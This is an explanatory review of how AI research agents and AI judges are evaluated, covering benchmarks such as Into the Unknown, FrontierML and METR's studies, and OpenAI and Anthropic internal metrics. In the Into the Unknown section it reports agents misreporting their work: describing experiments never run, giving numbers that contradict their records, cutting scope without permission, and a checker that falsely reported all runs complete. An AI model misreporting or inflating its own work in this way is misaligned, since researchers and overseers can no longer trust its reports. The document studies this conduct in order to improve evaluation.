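Giving judges tools is the most convincing remedy for factual mistakes, and Gandalf's results support it. The cheapest version in the main comparison cost well under a cent per criterion. Once Gandalf could open files and run code, though, adding access to financial databases or written advice about banking made no measurable difference to its accuracy.

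Using several judges helps when they make different mistakes. On RuVerBench, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21%, so combining their marks could remove many of the errors. Asking one model three to five times and taking the majority answer also improved accuracy, but further votes added little because the model makes some mistakes consistently. Different judges can also share a preference. On RQ-Bench, both judges favoured the model's questions, so a vote between them would not have corrected the error.

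Narrower criteria make a judge's task more factual. For *Skip What You Know*, a judge could search for an earlier method that removes examples during training and quote the closest match, rather than rate its originality. An expert could then check the quotation in a few minutes. Judges should also handle criteria in small batches. When Peng and colleagues gave models four or five criteria at once for a long software record, every model lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. However, a list of narrow criteria can leave out what made an idea good, as the results on narrowness suggest.

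People can estimate a model judge's error rate by checking a random sample of its marks. If the judge is wrong about 9% of the time, checking 350 marks gives an estimate within about three percentage points. At PaperBench's limit of 15 minutes per requirement, this would take at most 88 hours. But a random sample may miss the mistakes that matter most, because a system trained against the judge will exploit particular weaknesses. Some of the checks should therefore be on the highest-scoring outputs, where false passes are likely to be concentrated.

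### Tests that would settle the dispute

For factual checking, two experts should independently grade complete replications by current agents, and a third should settle their disagreements. A model judge could replace an expert if its error rate was no higher than the experts' on each kind of requirement, including both code and results. Some attempts should contain planted faults, such as invented numbers or a test set mixed into the training data, because such faults are serious but rare in ordinary samples.

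To test how well a model judges quality, researchers could compare its ratings with the average rating of a large expert panel, then compare each expert's ratings with the average of the others. If they also carried out the ideas, they could see whether the model or the experts better predicted which ones worked. A model that disagreed with experts but predicted results more accurately would be more useful than one that agreed with them.

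To test whether a judge stays reliable when systems are trained to raise its scores, researchers could train several systems against the same judge and save a version of each at regular intervals. Experts who didn't know the versions' order would grade the outputs, and a program would measure the results where possible. If the judge's scores rose together with the expert grades and the measured results, the judge would be safe to use for at least that much training. If its scores kept rising after the other measures had levelled off or fallen, developers should stop trusting it at the point where they diverged.

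## Whether success on separate tasks shows an ability to do research

Even a perfect judge could grade only the task it is given. If an agent scored well at proposing ideas, covering the literature, running experiments and predicting results, some people would conclude that it can almost do research, because research consists of those steps. Others think the hardest parts of research are choosing a problem, noticing mistakes and carrying a project from one step to the next, which separate tests mostly leave out.

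### Research as a chain of skills

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) treats AI research as a process in which every step has to go right, so one failure can hold up the rest. OpenAI classifies the work using Epoch AI's six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If an agent is weak in one phase, a test of that phase shows developers what to fix, while a failed project may not. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) defends tests of reasoning on the same grounds, as a way to find out why AI systems still fail at many practical projects.

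This view has a simple mathematical form. If a project has n steps, the chance of completing it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance of getting that step right when all the earlier ones were right. Separate tests estimate these chances, because the designers supply correct inputs. An agent that is 80% reliable at each of five steps would complete 33% of projects, and one that is 95% reliable would complete 77%. Poor results on whole projects are therefore compatible with good scores on the parts, and could improve quickly.

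Critics of this view think the formula leaves too much out. Researchers often repair earlier work, which raises the chance of success at every step. If an agent with an 80% success rate on each step can fix half of its mistakes, the rate rises to 90%, and it completes 59% of five-step projects instead of 33%. Separate tests reveal little about this ability because the agent never receives its own flawed work from an earlier step. The formula also doesn't account for whether the project was worth doing.

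How much the last point matters depends on what people want from the agent. Terminal-Bench-Science aims for agents that execute difficult workflows so that scientists can spend more time on work such as defining research questions. An agent could be very useful in that role without ever choosing a problem, but it could not replace the scientist.

### *Into the Unknown*: 135 papers and no complete success

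*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could carry a project from a research direction to a finished paper. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 directions for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in subjects including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some directions called for a better method, but about half were exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate. For these, the agent had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

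A similar direction for *Skip What You Know* might be to find a filter that saves time without losing accuracy when a fifth of the labels are wrong. The scientist would also set conditions, such as repeating each comparison several times and writing down the plan before the final test.

The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions their work had to meet. They could use the internet and had no time limit. Six projects came with eight powerful graphics processors each. If an agent stopped early, the researchers restarted it and had it check its own work, for up to five rounds. The 135 attempts took 1,943 hours in total, an average of about 14 hours each.

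Lee and colleagues checked each submission in three ways. The integrity check tested whether the work was honest and traceable, for example whether the numbers in the paper matched the records of the experiments. The completeness check covered the required code, files and records. The last check tested whether the work met the scientist's conditions for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. GPT-6 Astra then judged every submission four times, and a requirement counted as met only if GPT-6 Astra judged it met at least three times.

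| Model | Integrity requirements met | Other requirements met | Papers that passed the integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 of 15 |
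| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 of 15 |

No submission met every condition, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper did not match its code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper described work the agent had not done. The only complete submission, from Astra, passed the integrity check but did not meet the scientist's conditions for success.

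*Beyond fabrication* (2026) uses the same 135 papers to study another kind of error, misattributed numbers. In *Skip What You Know*, for example, an agent might report the 84% from correctly labelled emails as the result for mislabelled ones. A reader who only checked that the number appeared somewhere in the records would miss the mistake.

#### How strict the test was

Although the agents all scored zero, Astra met 84% of the requirements outside the integrity check and GLM-5.3 met 44%. A paper failed if it missed a single requirement, a rule that can understate agents' abilities, as on EXP-Bench. When Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the requirements, Astra met the scientists' conditions for success in four of its 15 papers, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so in three.

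Some of the failures also concerned record-keeping rather than science. Of the failed submissions, 128 had inadequate files or records, while only 83 missed the scientific targets. The judge raised no objection about those targets in the other 52 failures. Good records let other people check a result, but leaving out a log is a less serious fault than reaching a wrong conclusion.

The study has no human papers for comparison because nobody had pursued these directions before. A careful scientist might well pass the integrity check and still forget one of the required files. The zero therefore doesn't show how far the agents are from human researchers. If the scientists carried out a few of the projects themselves and submitted the results to the same judge, the study would have a human baseline.

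Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so its lead may be partly due to bias towards its own papers. That bias can't explain why every agent failed, since it would have made Astra's papers more likely to pass.

#### Why the agents failed

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts to find what went wrong. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it recognised that it had not met a requirement but described the shortfall instead of fixing it, and in 21 it reduced the scope of the project without permission.

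In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings, but its program scheduled them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported all 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started. Later reviews relied on the checker and repeated the mistake. The agent would have received full marks on a test that graded only whether it ran the scheduled experiments.

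GPT-5.6 Sol had a different problem. Its method beat the existing one when trained on part of the data but did worse when trained on all of it. The agent made substantial attempts to improve the method, then acknowledged that it had missed its targets and wrote the paper anyway. Reporting the failure honestly was good practice, but the agent had no deadline forcing it to stop, as a human researcher might have. Half of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts ended within 2.9 hours.

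More time alone does not seem to be enough to improve results. When two agents worked on the same paper, the slower one met a smaller share of the scientific and completeness requirements than the faster one about twice as often as it met a larger share, mainly because the slower agents were also the weaker ones. Among attempts by the same agent, time and results had no clear relationship.

These findings support the view that agents are weak at noticing errors and joining the steps. They provide no evidence on how well agents choose problems, because the scientists chose them. Lee and colleagues designed the test this way because, when an agent chooses its own question, a poor paper may be due to a bad idea, bad execution or both.

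### When the agent has to decide what to measure

FrontierML, which the startup Synthetic Sciences released in November 2026, leaves more of the decisions to the agent. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, it has 25 open challenges in machine learning, including training a language model without backpropagation. Each agent has 12 hours and access to papers, datasets and powerful graphics processors. It must devise its own measures of progress, run experiments and decide how far to trust the results. A hidden evaluation then scores the finished model or method.

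Hiding the evaluation addresses a weakness of tests such as the NanoGPT task, where the agent knows from the start how it will be scored. An agent asked to make email sorting cheaper might measure accuracy only on correctly labelled emails and conclude that its filter was harmless. If the hidden evaluation also included mislabelled emails, the agent would lose marks for choosing a poor measure, even if every experiment had run perfectly.

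Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the five models reached the benchmark's high-performance level on any challenge. How discouraging this is depends on how ambitious that level is. The result also doesn't show that choosing measures was the obstacle, because the challenges may be hard for other reasons. Rerunning the challenges with good measures supplied would separate these explanations. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of them with complete records of the agents' work, so other researchers could try this.

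Low scores alone don't prove that agents have trouble joining steps, because agents can do just as badly on separate tasks. Faisal (2026), in *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab*, reports on Mini-Frontier-Lab, a benchmark from Meta and four universities that divides the work of a language-model lab into 29 tasks, from the first stage of training to deploying a finished assistant. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, reached the human expert standard in 3.4% of its attempts. But on REE, Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions to 86% of the problems. Both benchmarks consist of separate tasks, so the difference must come from something other than joining steps, such as how hard the tasks are or where the designers set the pass mark.

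### Results that do not carry over

Another way to judge a benchmark is to check whether work that succeeds on it is useful elsewhere. METR tried this with code in 2025. Its earlier tests had suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of software tasks that took people an hour, but in a separate trial, experienced programmers had worked more slowly when they used AI tools. METR wanted to explain this slowdown.

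METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none ready for the project to accept.

Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four included too few tests for the new code, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on an average task. The agent had therefore done useful work, but less than passing the tests would suggest.

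The study is small, and METR used a basic scaffold and two projects with unusually high standards. Much better models have since replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The reason for the gap still applies, because a test program only detects the faults its author wrote it to detect. METR also suggested that training models on automatically scored tasks could improve those scores faster than the rest of their work. If so, benchmark scores would overstate progress by more each year. But the agent also made some progress on documentation and code quality, so these could improve at a similar pace but lag behind.

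Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a more recent case, in which Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, a group of AI agents, beat people on small models. The agents could measure every attempt there, but their winning method gave no significant gain in production training.

The agents' method may have depended on details of the small models or their data, or its gain in production may have been too small for the test to detect. Methods that people develop on small models can also fail in production, so it would be most informative to compare the share of human methods that work there with the share of agents' methods that do. One failed transfer isn't enough for that comparison, but it does show that beating people on a research task with a clear score doesn't guarantee an improvement in a real system.

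The gap between a test and real use can be much smaller in mathematics, because a correct proof is the product. In October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results from an internal model. Many of the proofs came with formal versions, which a program can check line by line. That program does some of the error-finding that the agents in *Into the Unknown* neglected. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because an unnoticed sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. The fault in Fable 5's checker spread through several results in a similar way.

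### Records of work inside AI companies

AI companies can also look at what agents do in the companies' own research. This avoids the artificial tasks of a benchmark, but the results depend on which work the researchers give the agents.

#### OpenAI's success rates

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI published in November. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

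In its September report, OpenAI measured success by having an AI agent classify the outcome of each task. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving tasks out can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose that 40 out of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and agents succeed in 46% of the other 60, which is about 28 tasks. The true success rate across all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 28%, if all the uncertain tasks failed, to 68%, if they all succeeded.

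Human help also affects what counts as success. The September report found that a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent that finishes a task after a researcher points out its mistake has been useful, but the researcher noticed the error, and whether agents can do that themselves is in dispute.

Success varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. The headline success rate therefore depends on how much of each type of work researchers delegate. If wₖ is the share of delegated tasks of type k and sₖ is the success rate for that type, then

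overall success rate = Σ wₖ × sₖ

Suppose agents succeed at 80% of checks on training runs and 20% of difficult coding tasks, and these rates stay the same from March to October. If checks make up 10% of the delegated tasks in March and difficult coding tasks make up the rest, the overall success rate is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20, or 26%. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of them, so that checks make up 45% by October, the overall rate rises to 47%. This rise is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported, even though the agents have not improved.

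The mix can also shift toward harder tasks, which would lower the success rate and could hide some of the agents' progress. In September, OpenAI said that its researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that its mix of tasks changed, so better models and better delegation could both have contributed to the change in its success rate. It could remove much of the effect of the changing mix by applying the March shares to the October success rates for each type of work. In the example, the adjusted rate would stay at 26%. This would not fully solve the problem, because researchers could still choose the easier tasks within each type.

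Neither success rate includes the work that researchers kept for themselves. As of August, very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. By making these separate goals, OpenAI treats success on assigned tasks as less than an ability to do research.

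The division of work between people and agents may be shifting. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development. But they said that Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months in exchange for access to the best agents. This is only an opinion, but it suggests that agents can be very valuable even while people choose the problems.

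#### Anthropic's estimate of who led the work

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

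Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person:

share led by Claude = human hours for tasks that Claude led / human hours for all tasks

Suppose a project has ten one-hour bug fixes and one 30-hour design. If Claude leads all the bug fixes and a person does the design, Claude has led 91% of the tasks but only 25% of the work. Weighting tasks by hours keeps many small jobs from dominating the figure. It also assumes that hours reflect importance, but choosing the question for *Skip What You Know* might have taken an afternoon, while the code took two weeks.

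Unlike OpenAI's success rate, this measure includes work people kept for themselves, so delegating only easy tasks would not produce a high score. But because agents are cheap, researchers may request extra analyses they would never have asked a person to do. If Anthropic counts those at the human rate, the share led by Claude will rise even if people do as much as before. The estimate also relies partly on Claude's ratings, which may be lenient, as the agents' ratings of their own work were in *Into the Unknown*.

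The two companies' figures can't be compared. An agent could succeed at 46% of delegated tasks and still lead only a small share of the research, if people delegated very little. It could also lead a large share while failing often, if people tried again after each failure.

#### Faster progress on clearly defined tasks

While a company's success rates and shares of work describe the process of research, METR looked for an effect on the results. In a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, it found that the company's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

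If this is right, agents can speed up AI research considerably without being able to do all of it. But METR had no comparable group working without AI, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative from the published version. Like the benchmarks it is based on, the measure is also limited because faster progress on clearly defined tasks may not mean faster progress on less well-defined ones. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) considers early evidence from another test, InnovationEval, and concludes that AI cannot yet do so.

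### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct check would be to test whether a system's scores on separate tasks predict the quality of its later research. A rough version is possible because six models were tested on both Terminal-Bench-Science and *Into the Unknown*. The share of workflows a model completed in Terminal-Bench-Science has a rank correlation of 0.77 with the share of scientific and completeness requirements it met in *Into the Unknown*, and 0.60 with the share of integrity requirements it met. Claude Opus 5 completed the most workflows, at 30%, but met fewer integrity requirements than Claude Opus 4.8, which completed 10.5%.

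This suggests that tests of separate workflows predict competence better than they predict honest reporting. With only six models, though, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so both results could be due to chance. Adding models from different years would make the correlation look stronger but would add little evidence, because almost every measure of AI has risen over time. A better test would compare systems from the same period. Researchers could record the benchmark scores first, give each system the same research budget, and count how many of its findings independent teams could replicate or how many of its methods a laboratory still used a year later.

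Another experiment would compare an agent's scores on separate steps with its success on whole projects. Scientists would complete some projects and keep the correct output of every step. An agent would attempt each step separately, starting from the scientists' work, and then attempt the whole project alone. Suppose the step scores predict that it will finish 33% of projects. If it finishes about that many, the separate tests measure the abilities that whole projects require. If it finishes only 10%, something goes wrong when it combines the steps. Detecting a difference this large with 80% probability would take about 26 projects, or somewhat more after accounting for uncertainty in the step scores. To find out which step causes the most failures, the researchers could then replace the agent's output with a scientist's, one step at a time, and let the agent continue from there.

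To collect records of real work, a company could choose a random sample of research tasks before anyone decided who should do them, and assign half to agents. The agents' success rate would then apply to the company's research tasks in general, not just those that researchers expected an agent to manage. Graders would have full access to the code and records but wouldn't know which tasks agents had done.

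Testing how well an AI chooses research questions takes longer, because a question's value may not be clear for years. Epoch AI suggests using existing ways of judging human work, such as best-paper awards at AI conferences. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad already graded AI solutions by the same standards as human ones. An award committee would judge the choice of question along with the rest of the work. But reviewers usually read only the paper, and most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* did not match their own code, so somebody would also need to rerun the experiments.
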